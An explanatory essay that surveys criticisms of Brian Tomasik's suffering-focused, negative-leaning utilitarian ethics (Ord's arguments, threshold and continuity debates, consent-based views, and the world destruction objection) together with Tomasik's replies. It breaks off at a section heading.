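# Criticisms of Brian Tomasik's suffering-focused ethics, and his replies

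## What does Tomasik believe about suffering, and what are his critics objecting to?

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who believes that preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating happiness. He writes about ethics, animals and the far future, on topics ranging from how painfully insects die to whether video-game characters matter morally. According to *Brian Tomasik*, a short page on his own site, he worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing and in 2013 helped start the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a think tank concerned with reducing suffering in the long-run future. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also has an entry titled *Brian Tomasik*, which says he is perhaps more responsible than anyone else for establishing the field of wild animal welfare. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence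 and argument how to do the most good.

Tomasik argues mostly within utilitarianism, which judges an act by how well or badly off it leaves everyone. Classical utilitarians look for the act that produces the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, and they count the two equally, so a unit of joy in one person cancels a unit of misery in another. Negative utilitarians also add up happiness and suffering, but they give suffering more weight. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, place them in a larger group of people who give priority to reducing suffering. Some people in that group are not utilitarians, and combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Such rights can rule out an unwelcome conclusion whatever the sum is. A utilitarian theory has no such rights built in, so its conclusions depend heavily on how it weighs suffering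 against happiness.

### Three forms of negative utilitarianism

Tomasik (2013), in *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, separates three positions:

- On the pure form, suffering is bad and happiness is neutral. The goal is the least total suffering.
- On the lexical-threshold form, some suffering is so intense that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, and no quantity of milder pain adds up to it. "Lexical" comes from the way a dictionary sorts words: the first letter decides, and later letters matter only in a tie. Tomasik's example is the brazen bull, a hollow metal bull in which executioners roasted people alive. One minute inside might be worse than any number of stubbed toes.
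- On the negative-leaning form, happiness can outweigh any suffering, but only in very large amounts. The same minute might take millions of years of happy life to make up for.

He reaches the three through a puzzle. He finds it intuitive that enough happiness can outweigh a small pain, since he would accept mild nausea for extra days with a good friend. It also seems to him that no pain is infinitely worse than another. But he would refuse a day in hell, which he pictures as drowning in lava while still fully able to feel pain, no matter how many days in heaven came with it.

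These three intuitions conflict if value grows linearly with the number of experiences, an assumption Tomasik states openly. Suppose a bout of nausea has a badness of 1 and the day in hell a badness of K, where K is enormous but finite. If some amount of happiness H makes up for the nausea, then K times H makes up for K bouts of nausea, and therefore for the day in hell. Someone who thought additional happiness counted for less and less, up to a ceiling, could keep all three intuitions. Under Tomasik's assumption, one has to be given up. Rejecting the claim about small pains gives the pure form, rejecting the claim that pains are only finitely bad gives the lexical-threshold form, and rejecting the refusal of hell gives the negative-leaning form.

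Tomasik says he does not know which of these intuitions to drop. Small pains seem acceptable to him, though he suspects that his wish for good moments is partly a bias that comes from already existing. He argues against a threshold with a series of burns: one day at 1,000°C, ten days at 999°C, a hundred days at 998°C, and so on down to 10^950 days at 50°C. Each step looks worse overall than the one before, which suggests that enough mild burning could be worse than the day in hell. But he adds that a brain may enter a different kind of state somewhere along the series. He also knows the standard reply about hell, that human feelings don't keep up with very large numbers, but says he still refuses it. The inconsistency doesn't embarrass him, because he thinks of his brain as a jumble of impulses and wouldn't expect its judgments to agree.

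A few weeks earlier, in February 2013, the philosopher Toby Ord had published a critique, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, that sorts the same range of views into four types: Absolute, Lexical, Lexical Threshold and Weak.

| Ord's label | Tomasik's form | Can happiness outweigh suffering? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | Pure | No; happiness has no value of its own |
| Lexical | None | No, though it has value and can break ties |
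| Lexical Threshold | Lexical-threshold | Yes, up to some limit |
| Weak | Negative-leaning | Yes, at a price that favours suffering |

The gap in the second row matters little to Tomasik's position, because none of his three solutions to the puzzle results in lexical negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing a single pinprick takes priority over any amount of bliss.

The match in the third row is loose, despite the shared name. Ord defines the threshold as an *amount* of suffering, which many small pains might reach together. Tomasik defines it by *intensity* within one sufferer, so no number of stubbed toes can reach it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, uses Ord's label but defines it over whole lives: there is some level of lifetime misery such that adding one person at that level makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added too. An argument against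 one of these versions may not apply to the others.

### The million-to-one figure

Tomasik can leave the question open because he thinks all three forms recommend roughly the same actions. He estimates that humanity's future holds between one and ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and is certain that the ratio does not exceed 1,000 to 1. Since no objective fact determines how much happiness or suffering an organism feels, he uses the units that the median classical utilitarian would use. He says that even if he settled on the negative-leaning form, he would want more than 1,000,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, measured the same way.

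Take the hopeful end of his range, a future with 10 units of happiness for every unit of suffering:

- A classical utilitarian scores it at 10 − 1 = +9 and welcomes it.
- At a weight of 1,000,000, a negative-leaning utilitarian scores it at 10 − 1,000,000 = −999,990.
- A pure negative utilitarian ignores the 10 and, on the same scale, gets −1,000,000.

The last two scores differ by one part in 100,000. Even at 1,000 to 1, the happiness would offset only a thousandth of the weighted suffering. On the lexical-threshold form, the happiness cannot make up for the suffering in that future if any of it passes the threshold. Tomasik adds that a pure negative utilitarian can still care vastly more about agony than about discomfort. Agony is not astronomically rarer than mild pain, so preventing it may well take priority on that form too.

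This agreement comes from the size of Tomasik's number, though, not from negative-leaning utilitarianism as such. Somebody who counts suffering five times as heavily as happiness scores the same future at 10 − 5 = +5 and sides with the classical utilitarian. Tomasik didn't measure either figure. The 10 is a guess about the future, and the million reflects how strongly he feels. The agreement also holds only for large totals that mix happiness and suffering. A pure negative utilitarian would prefer nothing to a paradise with one pinprick in it, while someone who weights suffering a million to one would accept the paradise. The difference may well be negligible when deciding where to donate, but it matters for philosophical criticism because an objection can defeat one form of the view without defeating another.

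### Why suffering comes first

One possible justification for such a weight is that pain is by nature stronger than pleasure, and Tomasik thinks this is true of animals as evolution made them. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) relays the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation that the worst single event in an animal's life can prevent it from having any more offspring, while the best gives it a chance at one pregnancy or a rise in status. It therefore makes sense that pain is stronger in these animals.

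But he doubts that the imbalance extends to every possible mind. Most of the brain processes he lists for suffering have an opposite in happiness. Suffering teaches an animal to avoid what it just did and sets it planning how to make the feeling stop, while happiness teaches it to repeat what it did and sets it planning how to make the feeling last. Stress hormones and bodily changes are less neatly opposite, but he doubts that they make up most of what matters. So he grants that pleasure and pain may be roughly symmetric as brain processes, and that some mind could feel a joy as strong as torture. He still defends the moral claim that preventing the torture would be urgent in a way that creating the joy would not.

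By conceding that happiness and suffering might be equally intense, Tomasik gives up one possible argument for his priorities. If suffering were more intense, a classical utilitarian could count that difference in the sum and arrive at many of the same priorities without giving suffering special weight. His concession means he has to defend the moral asymmetry without relying on a difference in intensity.

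His main support for it is a thought experiment. You are in an empty room with a button. Pressing it creates one tortured mind and two blissful minds, with the torture and the bliss about equally strong, and you can do nothing to help the tortured one. If you don't press it, nothing happens. Tomasik finds it obvious that you should not press the button. He suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he cites no survey.

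Tomasik considers several ways of explaining the reaction away. One is that people may be unable to imagine a happiness as strong as torture. He suggests scaling both down to levels people can imagine, and expects many would still refuse. Another is that the unfairness may repel us, and that we would press if one person alternated between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He replies that during the torture the person still wants only for it to stop, and that later bliss does not relieve that moment. A third is that we may dislike having caused the torment ourselves. He partly concedes this, allowing that fewer people might choose to make three existing minds vanish. He still thinks the original case is more relevant, because he expects most future suffering to come from people actively spreading computing power across the galaxy.

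Even if everyone refused to press the button, their refusal would support a ratio much lower than a million to one. The button offers two for one, so anyone who weights suffering slightly more than twice as heavily as happiness will refuse. To support a ratio near Tomasik's, people would have to keep refusing even when offered a million blissful minds. The case also mixes the question of how to weigh suffering against happiness with the question of whether creating new happy people is good at all. Ord warns against mixing them. Someone may see little value in creating new happy people and still think that happiness counts fully for people who already exist.

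Tomasik believes that nonexistence harms nobody: "People who never exist aren't sad that they don't exist." Critics reply that such people would have been glad to exist. He answers that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, would also be glad to exist and get its wish, yet we don't consider a universe without paperclips a tragedy. He partly concedes the point, because people alive now care about future happiness and because he sometimes feels that creating wonderful experiences would be good if it carried no risk, but he doesn't find creating them urgent.

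Tomasik doesn't think readers who do find it urgent are making a mistake. "There is no right answer," he writes, only differing intuitions that sometimes conflict. Philosophers call this position moral anti-realism. He thinks his own focus on suffering very likely comes from the same evolved bias that makes pain feel more intense than pleasure, and that in a world of mild pains and overwhelming joys he might have had the opposite priorities. He doesn't see this as a reason to change his mind, since everyone's values have some such history.

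Given this position, a critic who shows that Tomasik's view has a repellent consequence gives him a reason to change it only if the consequence repels him too, and he can always reply that his intuitions differ. Likewise, the button case does not oblige a classical utilitarian to give up their view. An appeal to differing intuitions does not answer the charge that his view is incoherent or that he is mistaken about what the future will probably contain.

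### What the critics object to

Ord is an unusual critic because he shares so much with the people he criticizes. He co-founded effective altruism, founded Giving What We Can, whose members give to highly effective charities, and wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* lists him as a senior researcher there. In his essay, he says that he is very sympathetic to utilitarianism and will argue only against the asymmetry. He calls it perfectly reasonable to concentrate on relieving suffering where that does more good than promoting happiness. He and Tomasik could therefore agree on a good deal of present-day charity, but they disagree about whether a future with both great happiness and some terrible suffering is worth having.

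Ord addresses his essay to unnamed friends and acquaintances in effective altruism who call themselves negative utilitarians, not to Tomasik in particular. The only contemporary defender whose view he discusses by name is the philosopher David Pearce. Tomasik quotes and answers Ord in the 2015 essay, but some of Ord's arguments target positions that Tomasik may not hold. Ord's essay still matters to Tomasik's case because it seems to have been quite influential, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* grants.

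Ord opens with an appeal to authority, saying that to the best of his knowledge no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) disputes this, citing among others Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who place themselves in "the negative utilitarian family". He also points out that philosophers who use the term usually mean a view concerned only with reducing suffering, so a lack of support for that view is little evidence of what they think of the negative-leaning form. Knutsson is more convincing here, though having more supporters does not make it any more plausible that suffering deserves extra weight.

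Critics of views like Tomasik's make three complaints that are easy to confuse. Ord's main complaint is the philosophical one that giving suffering extra weight is indefensible. He argues that either nobody can explain coherently what it means for suffering to count more, or anyone who applied the weighting would override trade-offs that people gladly make in their own lives.

A critic could accept the weight Tomasik gives to suffering and still object that it would justify destroying the world, since an empty planet contains no suffering. Whether this objection applies to his view depends partly on facts, including what would happen if humanity died out or if an attempt to end it failed.

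The remaining complaint is about the people who hold Tomasik's views. Some effective altruists fear that people who would prefer an empty world make unreliable allies, and that one of them with access to a dangerous technology might act on that preference. Showing that the theory is right or wrong would not settle this worry, because it depends on how people with Tomasik's values have reason to treat those who do not share them.

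## Do Ord's arguments defeat Tomasik's weighting of suffering?

Ord argues against each form of negative utilitarianism, from the strictest to the mildest, and ends with an argument against all of them. He expects readers who give up one form to fall back on a milder one. Tomasik has not settled on a form, so he can lose several of these arguments and keep most of his priorities. Ord's arguments defeat Tomasik's weighting only if they rule out every form he could adopt.

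### Utopia and the rose thorn

The indifference argument starts with a utopia full of love and joy, in which nobody suffers. Something then threatens to take away almost all of this happiness, leaving the inhabitants with no pleasures except piped music and potatoes. Nobody would suffer in that world either, so the pure form ranks the two equally. Ord thinks you would have to be crazy to agree. In his pinprick argument, one of the utopia's inhabitants pricks a thumb on a rose and finds that the scent already makes up for the pain. Anyone who ranks the smallest pain above all happiness must still choose the world of music and potatoes for everybody if that would prevent the prick.

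The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Ord begins inside the utopia, which leads readers to picture people losing something and minding the loss. If we instead imagine an empty universe and ask which world to create, it is less obvious that a world of untroubled people who want nothing more would be a bad choice. This is a fair correction to the indifference argument but a weaker reply to the pinprick argument, because the person with the sore thumb thinks the rose was worth it. The Center answers that the painful moment is itself a victim, and that pleasure at another moment does not make up for it, but this is hard to believe about such a slight pain.

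Tomasik doesn't seem to believe the pure form either. In a 2021 EA Forum discussion, a critic asked him to imagine that people experience, just before death, more happiness than all of humanity has felt so far, but must also feel one pinprick. Tomasik admitted that this seems worth it to him, probably even if somebody else had to feel the pinprick and got nothing in return. He also said he would probably create blissful people if doing so harmed nobody. Both judgments conflict with the pure form, but he keeps it as an option because he opposes allowing torture for the sake of bliss more strongly than he holds either judgment.

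### The continuity argument

Ord argues against thresholds by imagining a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. For example, if the series has 100 steps and the badness doubles at each, agony is 2^100, or about 10^30, times as bad as the pinprick. If one happy year makes up for a pinprick, then 10^30 happy years make up for the agony, as long as the value of happiness keeps adding up. A defender of the threshold can avoid this conclusion only by accepting a sudden jump in badness between two nearly identical pains, a jump when one more person gets a pinprick, or a limit to how much good happiness can do.

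Tomasik's puzzle about small pains, finite pains and the day in hell and his series of ever milder burns both come from the same reasoning. Ord's argument does not show which of the three intuitions to drop. Tomasik could give up his refusal of the day in hell, but that would leave him with the negative-leaning form, on which Ord's conclusion is true.

Defenders of the threshold have several replies, though some are of little use to Tomasik. Knutsson (2016) suggests a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 1 million units, it could outweigh suffering with a badness of 500,000 but not suffering with a badness of 2 million. Tomasik rules this out by assuming that value grows in proportion to the number of experiences. Knutsson also says that a defender can rank agony above any number of milder pains without calling it "infinitely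 worse", and the Center for Reducing Suffering adds that Ord assumes ordinary numbers can represent value. But Tomasik also works with ordinary numbers, or with a larger system that includes infinite ones. On either scale, a finite chain that ends in an infinitely bad pain must contain a step from finite to infinite badness.

The latest version of the argument doesn't depend on infinity. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses two premises. The first is that making a pain very slightly milder while inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people makes things worse. The second is that "worse than" is transitive, so if every step in a series makes things worse, the end is worse than the beginning. In his example, boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is bad, boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees is worse, and boiling 10,000 at 199.98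 is worse still. After 9,000 such steps, 10^18,000 people are sitting in uncomfortably hot water at 110 degrees. The two premises imply that this is worse than one person boiling.

A critic in the 2021 discussion made the same argument with headaches, calling it the sequencing objection. One headache of 100,000 units is less bad than five of 99,999 units, which are less bad than 25 of 99,998, and so on down to a vast number of mild headaches. The critic named Tomasik and Knutsson as defenders of the threshold, but Tomasik does not commit himself to it. In his reply, he suggested the negative-leaning form as a compromise and said he gives it some credence, partly because he worries that he is failing to grasp how large the numbers are.

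Tomasik defends the threshold against one version of the complaint. He says unbearable pain and barely noticeable pain are different, even if a smooth series connects them. Knutsson makes the same point about baldness, noting that some people are bald and some are not, although no single hair makes the difference. Tomasik also describes how one might find an exact boundary. A person would be offered a large reward for spending a minute in hot water, with a button that ends the pain and forfeits the reward. That minute would then be simulated at every whole temperature from 40°C to 150°C. The person might press the button at 55, 57 and 58 degrees and at everything above 60. The results would show exactly which temperatures were unbearable for that person, in that mood and with that reward.

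The answer would change with a different reward or a different mood. Tomasik concedes that a defender who has to choose between 81.2°C and 81.3°C would just have to pick one. He also sees that vagueness could weaken the case for a threshold. If being unbearable is a matter of degree, a speck of dust in the eye might be very slightly unbearable, and enough specks would then add up to more than fifty years of torture.

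Vagueness can explain why nobody can say which of the 9,000 steps fails to make things worse, but not how every step could make things worse while the last situation is still better than the first. Anyone who keeps the threshold and accepts that "worse than" carries over from step to step has to say that at some point multiplying the victims doesn't make up for a temperature difference none of them could feel. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay argues that light touch and agony use different nerve fibres and brain circuits, so no number of dust specks can produce agony. This may well be true, but no one claimed otherwise. The dispute is about whether enough small pains, each staying small, could be worse than a large one.

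Risk makes the threshold even harder to defend. Following the philosopher Michael Huemer, Bentham's Bulldog compares sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe with taking a one in Rayo's number chance of preventing a single torture. Rayo's number is so large that the chance is practically zero. Yet if preventing torture takes priority over preventing any number of stubbed toes, the natural way to extend that priority to gambles is to take the chance. A defender can reply that how bad torture is and how we should treat tiny probabilities are separate questions, but must then explain how we should treat them. The negative-leaning form avoids the problem because it implies that a small enough chance of preventing torture is worth less than a guaranteed smaller good.

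### What could it mean for suffering to count more?

Ord thinks the negative-leaning form is incoherent. Before you can weight suffering more heavily than happiness, you need to know which amounts of the two are equal, and he sees no natural unit for comparing them. He can think of only two ways to create one. If you measure both by their moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, so you can't give suffering extra weight. If you measure them by how much they contribute to a person's wellbeing, the view makes sense, but he thinks his worse-for-everyone argument defeats it.

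Ord's critics propose other units for comparing happiness and suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests felt intensity. Knutsson mentions just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that someone can detect, though he is inclined to agree with Ord that it is unclear how happiness and suffering could share a scale. Both point out that classical utilitarians have the same difficulty, since they need to know what it means for suffering and happiness to count equally.

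Tomasik applies his million-to-one weight to amounts of pleasure and pain that a typical classical utilitarian would call equal. Suppose such a person would accept an hour of some pain in return for ten hours of some pleasure. Tomasik would want ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. This figure is coherent, though some may find it absurd. It measures how far his rate of exchange is from other people's. He could also state his rate without relying on the utilitarian's judgment of which amounts are equal, by saying how many years of happy life would make up for one minute in the brazen bull.

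This answers the charge of incoherence but not the worse-for-everyone argument. A classical utilitarian who settles on ten hours presumably does so by asking what would leave the person better off, so the units Tomasik borrows are units of wellbeing, at least as classical utilitarians judge it.

### Trades that people want to make

People often accept some suffering for a greater benefit, as when they exercise, work hard to buy nicer food or sprint for the bus to avoid missing the start of a play. Ord asks us to suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, measured by what each contributes to their wellbeing. Each person gains 10 − 5 = 5 units of wellbeing. But if suffering counts ten times as much, the moral score is 10 − 50 = −40 per person. The theory then implies that we should prevent a trade that everybody wants and that leaves everybody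 better off. With a weight of a million, the score is 10 − 5,000,000 = −4,999,990.

Knutsson doubts that everyday life contains many clear examples of people accepting suffering only to gain happiness. Exercise also prevents illness and poor sleep, and a healthy person running for a bus may not be suffering at all. The clearest case he can find is a volunteer who lets a medical company make them ill and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it would be reasonable to call that imprudent. These are good objections to the everyday examples, but they don't affect Ord's numerical example, which stipulates what people lose and gain.

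Knutsson also suggests, more directly, that suffering may be worse *for the person* than an equal magnitude of happiness is good for them. Then the trade would harm those who make it, and what is right would no longer conflict with what is good for people. But people who want the trade would have to be mistaken about their own interests. They might sometimes be if the weight on suffering is modest, but a weight of a million implies that almost anyone who has ever put up with discomfort purely for fun has made a serious mistake. Knutsson also suggests denying that anything is good or bad for an individual, which leaves only brain processes and moral judgments about them. This would answer Ord's complaint, but most people would find it harder to accept than the complaint itself.

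The Center for Reducing Suffering replies with the reverse case. Some people would refuse 5 units of intense suffering even for 10 units of intense pleasure, and classical utilitarians would have to say that these people should accept. So Ord's preferred theory can also override people's choices. In practice, followers of either theory would have strong reasons not to interfere, because forcing or forbidding such trades would do a great deal of harm.

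Ord told Tomasik that anyone who gives suffering more urgency than the sufferers do is substituting his own tastes for theirs, like someone who thinks mushrooms are bad for everyone because he dislikes them. Tomasik is willing to use the sufferer's own scale, but he replies that this scale changes. Someone in a calm mood may agree to be tortured for a large enough reward and then, under torture, give up all future pleasure to make it stop. Asking people afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because they forget how bad their pain was. Some also never change their minds, such as the burn patient Dax Cowart, who still thought in retrospect that it would have been better to die. Tomasik concludes that there is no neutral moment from which to judge, and he sides with the person-moment in agony, meaning the person as they are at that instant, considered apart from their earlier and later selves.

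He develops this into a rule he calls consent-based negative utilitarianism. Happiness can outweigh suffering if the sufferer would agree, at every moment of the pain, to go on for the sake of what comes later. If at any moment they would rather stop, no later happiness can make up for the suffering. A runner who could slow down at any time and doesn't has consented throughout, so Ord's ordinary trades are acceptable under this rule. The rule also makes the threshold less arbitrary by placing it at the intensity where the sufferer would press "Stop" instead of "Continue".

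This largely answers Ord, but only for a version of the threshold form that gives no extra weight to bearable pain. If Tomasik applied his million-to-one weight to all suffering, he would still have to condemn the runner. He can't use consent to defend the negative-leaning form unless he gives up the extra weight on pain below the threshold, and the continuity argument gave him a reason to prefer the negative-leaning form.

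Tomasik himself raises several problems with the rule. Someone who gets a pinprick so that others can enjoy paradise gets nothing in return, so they have no selfish reason to consent. Taken literally, the rule would let that one person veto paradise. Tomasik therefore asks instead whether the person would consent if they were going to live through all the world's pleasures and pains afterwards. Most people would then accept a pinprick and refuse torture. But he admits that it's not quite coherent to imagine one human brain having every experience in the world, including those of other animals, and that some people might not care about paradise enough to accept even the pinprick. The revised rule also replaces actual consent with the hypothetical consent of someone who would experience other people's happiness as their own. This is odd for someone who thinks that a person's own later happiness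 fails to compensate them for agony.

Many minds can't consent at all. Simple animals may be unable to weigh a present pain against a future gain, and even in a human brain, some processes may object while the person as a whole agrees. This is a serious gap for Tomasik, because it is unclear how the consent rule applies to most of the creatures he worries about, such as insects and wild animals.

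Elliot Olds suggested changing the test so that someone who agreed to be tortured for a reward could choose, during the torture, either to cease to exist or to have their brain reset to the moment before they agreed. After a reset, they would make the same decision again. Resetting ends the pain immediately without rejecting the bargain, so Olds thinks that choosing it would show they still endorse the bargain. Tomasik expects that he would choose not to exist, because he wouldn't want the torture to happen again, but he grants that others might choose differently. The example shows that someone can want the pain to stop and still think the reward is worth it, whereas the original rule treats wanting the pain to stop as a judgment that the reward isn't worth it.

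Several of Tomasik's readers raise the hardest objection. Someone might calmly decide that a short period of extreme pleasure is not worth a long period of suffering afterwards, but then taste the pleasure and, in that moment, accept any amount of future suffering to make it continue. These readers ask why that person-moment shouldn't decide. Tomasik calls the resulting view consent-based positive utilitarianism and accepts that it is a valid position. He prefers his own view only because it fits his emotional sense of what matters. His appeal to the moment of agony therefore can't justify giving priority to suffering, since an appeal to the moment of ecstasy would justify the opposite. The appeal helps him describe a coherent view that lets people go running, but it gives Ord no reason to adopt that view.

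### Do philosophers reject the view?

Besides Arrhenius and Bykvist, Knutsson's counterexamples to Ord's claim about mainstream philosophers include J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Thomas Metzinger, who proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism". Some of this support is qualified. Metzinger offers his principle as something people can accept alongside their other goals, and Clark Wolf, also on Knutsson's list, defends his version for social and population choices. The Center for Reducing Suffering names a wider group who see some moral asymmetry between suffering and happiness, including G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, but many of them reject utilitarianism, and none of this supports a weight of a million.

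In a 2023 journal article, Mogensen gives philosophers a better reason to take the threshold seriously. He derives the threshold from claims many of them already find plausible. One is that some number of lives of unrelieved torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Another is that adding enough lives that are not worth living to a population makes the result worse overall, however many good lives we also add. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it.

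To prove this, suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand. Then ten tortured lives would be no worse than ten thousand slightly bad ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the claim about torture. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Now add a trillion wonderful lives. Some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps a quadrillion, would outweigh them. But one tortured life is worse than that quadrillion, so it also outweighs the trillion wonderful lives. The same reasoning works for any number of wonderful lives.

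Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and he isn't persuaded that intuition directly supports it. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, and many readers feel they would leave. Mogensen suspects they are reacting to the way the city uses the child. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country, and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness as a side effect, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

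One could avoid the threshold by saying that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of slightly bad ones. Or one could deny the claim about torture and accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than billions of lives of agony. The continuity argument supports this second option, and some people accept it openly. In *All pains are comparable?*, Grilo (2026) writes that he would rather warm slightly cold soil for enough nematodes, which are tiny worms, than prevent a trillion human-years of extreme torture. If Tomasik thinks that cold nematodes suffer at all, he would have to accept a similar trade on the pure or the negative-leaning form, because both allow enough small pains to outweigh any agony.

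## Would Tomasik's view approve of ending the world?

If suffering matters as much as Tomasik thinks, an empty world might be better than ours. Critics treat this as a reason to reject views like his, and philosophers call their objection the world destruction argument. Against the pure form it goes like this:

1. The right act is whichever one leads to the least suffering.
2. If life on Earth continues, it will contain an enormous amount of suffering.
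3. Someone able to kill every sentient being painlessly would prevent all of that suffering and cause none.
4. On the pure form, that person should therefore do it.
5. But doing it would be terribly wrong, so the pure form must be false.

Knutsson (2017), in a paper published in *Inquiry* in 2019, traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own theory in 1955. Hedenius held that no good could make up for certain evils, which is closer to the lexical-threshold form than to the pure one. R. N. Smart made the argument in English in a 1958 response to Karl Popper, and coined the name "negative utilitarianism". Popper had written that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain, and that we should demand the least avoidable suffering for all. According to Ord, Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were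 the test of a right act, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Tomasik can't give this answer, because he judges acts by how much suffering they cause and prevent.

In Ord's version of the objection, a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means, because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering in everyday life. Most people want humanity to continue because they see some positive value in it, but someone who only wants to minimise suffering can't give that reason.

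A negative-leaning utilitarian can count happiness against suffering, so the argument doesn't affect every form of negative utilitarianism equally. On this view, a world is worse than nothing only if the weight on suffering exceeds the ratio of happiness to suffering. But Tomasik's million-to-one weight is far above any ratio he thinks the future could have, so in practice this view does little to help him answer the argument.

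Ord also applies this reasoning to individual lives. If the average life has negative value, then other things being equal, it is good when somebody commits a murder or when your mother dies. A negative utilitarian would have to consider her death roughly as good as removing all her suffering and letting her live on in constant bliss. Ord doubts that her family's grief could outweigh so great a benefit, especially since she would die later anyway and cause almost as much grief then. On this view, he argues, the best healthcare system would save as few lives as possible, so we should copy failed states such as North Korea instead of France or Germany.

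The healthcare example is the weaker one. People in failed states often die slowly and without pain relief, so negative utilitarians have no reason to admire healthcare there. They would want a system that was excellent at relieving pain but did not try to prolong life for its own sake, and that conclusion is still hard to accept.

What the view implies about the mother depends on which form of it Tomasik adopts. In a list of his beliefs on his site, Reducing Suffering, he says his intuitions lean toward a threshold below which everyday pains don't really matter. On that view, a woman's death gains nothing if she would never have suffered past the threshold. But if she was going to have a few hours of agony at the end of a long and happy life, dying painlessly before then would still be better, however many good years she missed.

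### Would classical utilitarians have to do the same?

Knutsson, who began his paper while working for the institute that Tomasik helped start, replies that classical utilitarianism has equally disturbing implications. He revives an argument that Dale Jamieson described in 1984. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose future would contain slightly more total wellbeing, say +101 instead of +100, a classical utilitarian would have to say that killing everyone is right.

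In some cases, classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone and replacing them, while pure negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose our future would contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, for a net total of 80, while our replacements would have 1,000 of happiness and 500 of suffering, for a net total of 500. Replacing us would increase the net total, but it would also increase suffering from 20 to 500.

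Knutsson finds the classical verdict more objectionable. People accept killing more readily when it prevents something terrible, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, than when it makes room for more happiness. Two common defences of utilitarianism are that killing would almost never have the best results in real life, and that a good utilitarian would develop a character that made her unable to kill. Knutsson thinks both defences work about equally well for either theory.

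A classical utilitarian could answer that their theory requires killing everyone only if a better population would replace them, while pure negative utilitarianism requires it whenever it is possible. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count the situations in which each theory would require killing. The objection is fair, but critics usually have in mind a case where everyone dies and nobody replaces them. Classical utilitarians would approve of that only if they expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

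Knutsson's reply therefore shows at most that both theories face the same objection. A critic who prefers classical utilitarianism can't reject the rival theory merely because that theory could require killing everyone. But the reply doesn't make killing everyone any more acceptable, and people who think it is wrong to kill the innocent whatever the benefit can reject both theories.

### Fewer humans, more wild animals

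The world destruction argument usually concerns the end of all sentient life. If only humans died out, wild animals would remain, and Tomasik thinks there would probably be more of them. He makes this point on Reducing Suffering in an essay addressed to antinatalists, who believe it is wrong to have children. He writes that humans have plausibly reduced the world's wild-animal populations by 10% or more, mainly by taking over their habitats. He estimates that a typical person prevents about 14 million insect-years of suffering per year, and that each insect-year includes about ten painful deaths. Over an American lifetime of 79 years, that comes to 14 million × 10 × 79, or about 11 billion insects that are never born.

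Tomasik says these figures are enormously uncertain, and they matter only if insects can suffer. But if he is right, human extinction would increase suffering on Earth, and the death of the mother in Ord's example might too. This gives Tomasik an answer to Ord, but it is awkward because it treats her life as valuable for preventing insects from existing.

Tomasik thinks space colonisation reverses the conclusion. Humans displace other animals on Earth, where life is abundant, but in a galaxy where life is rare they would add sentient beings by taking animals to other planets or simulating minds on computers. He compares wild-animal suffering on one planet for another 800 million years or so with suffering on billions of planets for trillions of years. His case against humanity's survival therefore rests almost entirely on what humans or their successors might do beyond Earth.

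### How likely is colonisation to increase suffering?

In an essay from early 2013, Tomasik thought there was about a 70% chance that space colonisation would be net bad. He said that if he had to decide immediately, he would press a hypothetical button that would prevent our descendants from colonising the galaxy without killing anyone. He mainly feared that people with vast computing power would use some of it to simulate suffering, out of cruelty or for other purposes. The remaining 30% covered futures in which humans persuade cruel alien civilisations to change, rescue suffering animals on other planets or discover some unforeseen way to prevent suffering.

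Tomasik (2011) explains in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that the 70% refers only to total suffering, not happiness. A classical utilitarian could accept the figure and still want humans to colonise space, because the happiness might outweigh the suffering. The disagreement with Ord is therefore partly about values, even where it seems to be about the future.

Tomasik's estimate has hardly changed. He last updated that essay on 2 July 2019, and it still gives about 70%. His undated list of beliefs gives 72%, though he warns that most of its numbers are quick intuitive guesses. He did change his mind about whether preventing disasters helps.

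### Would preventing disasters reduce suffering?

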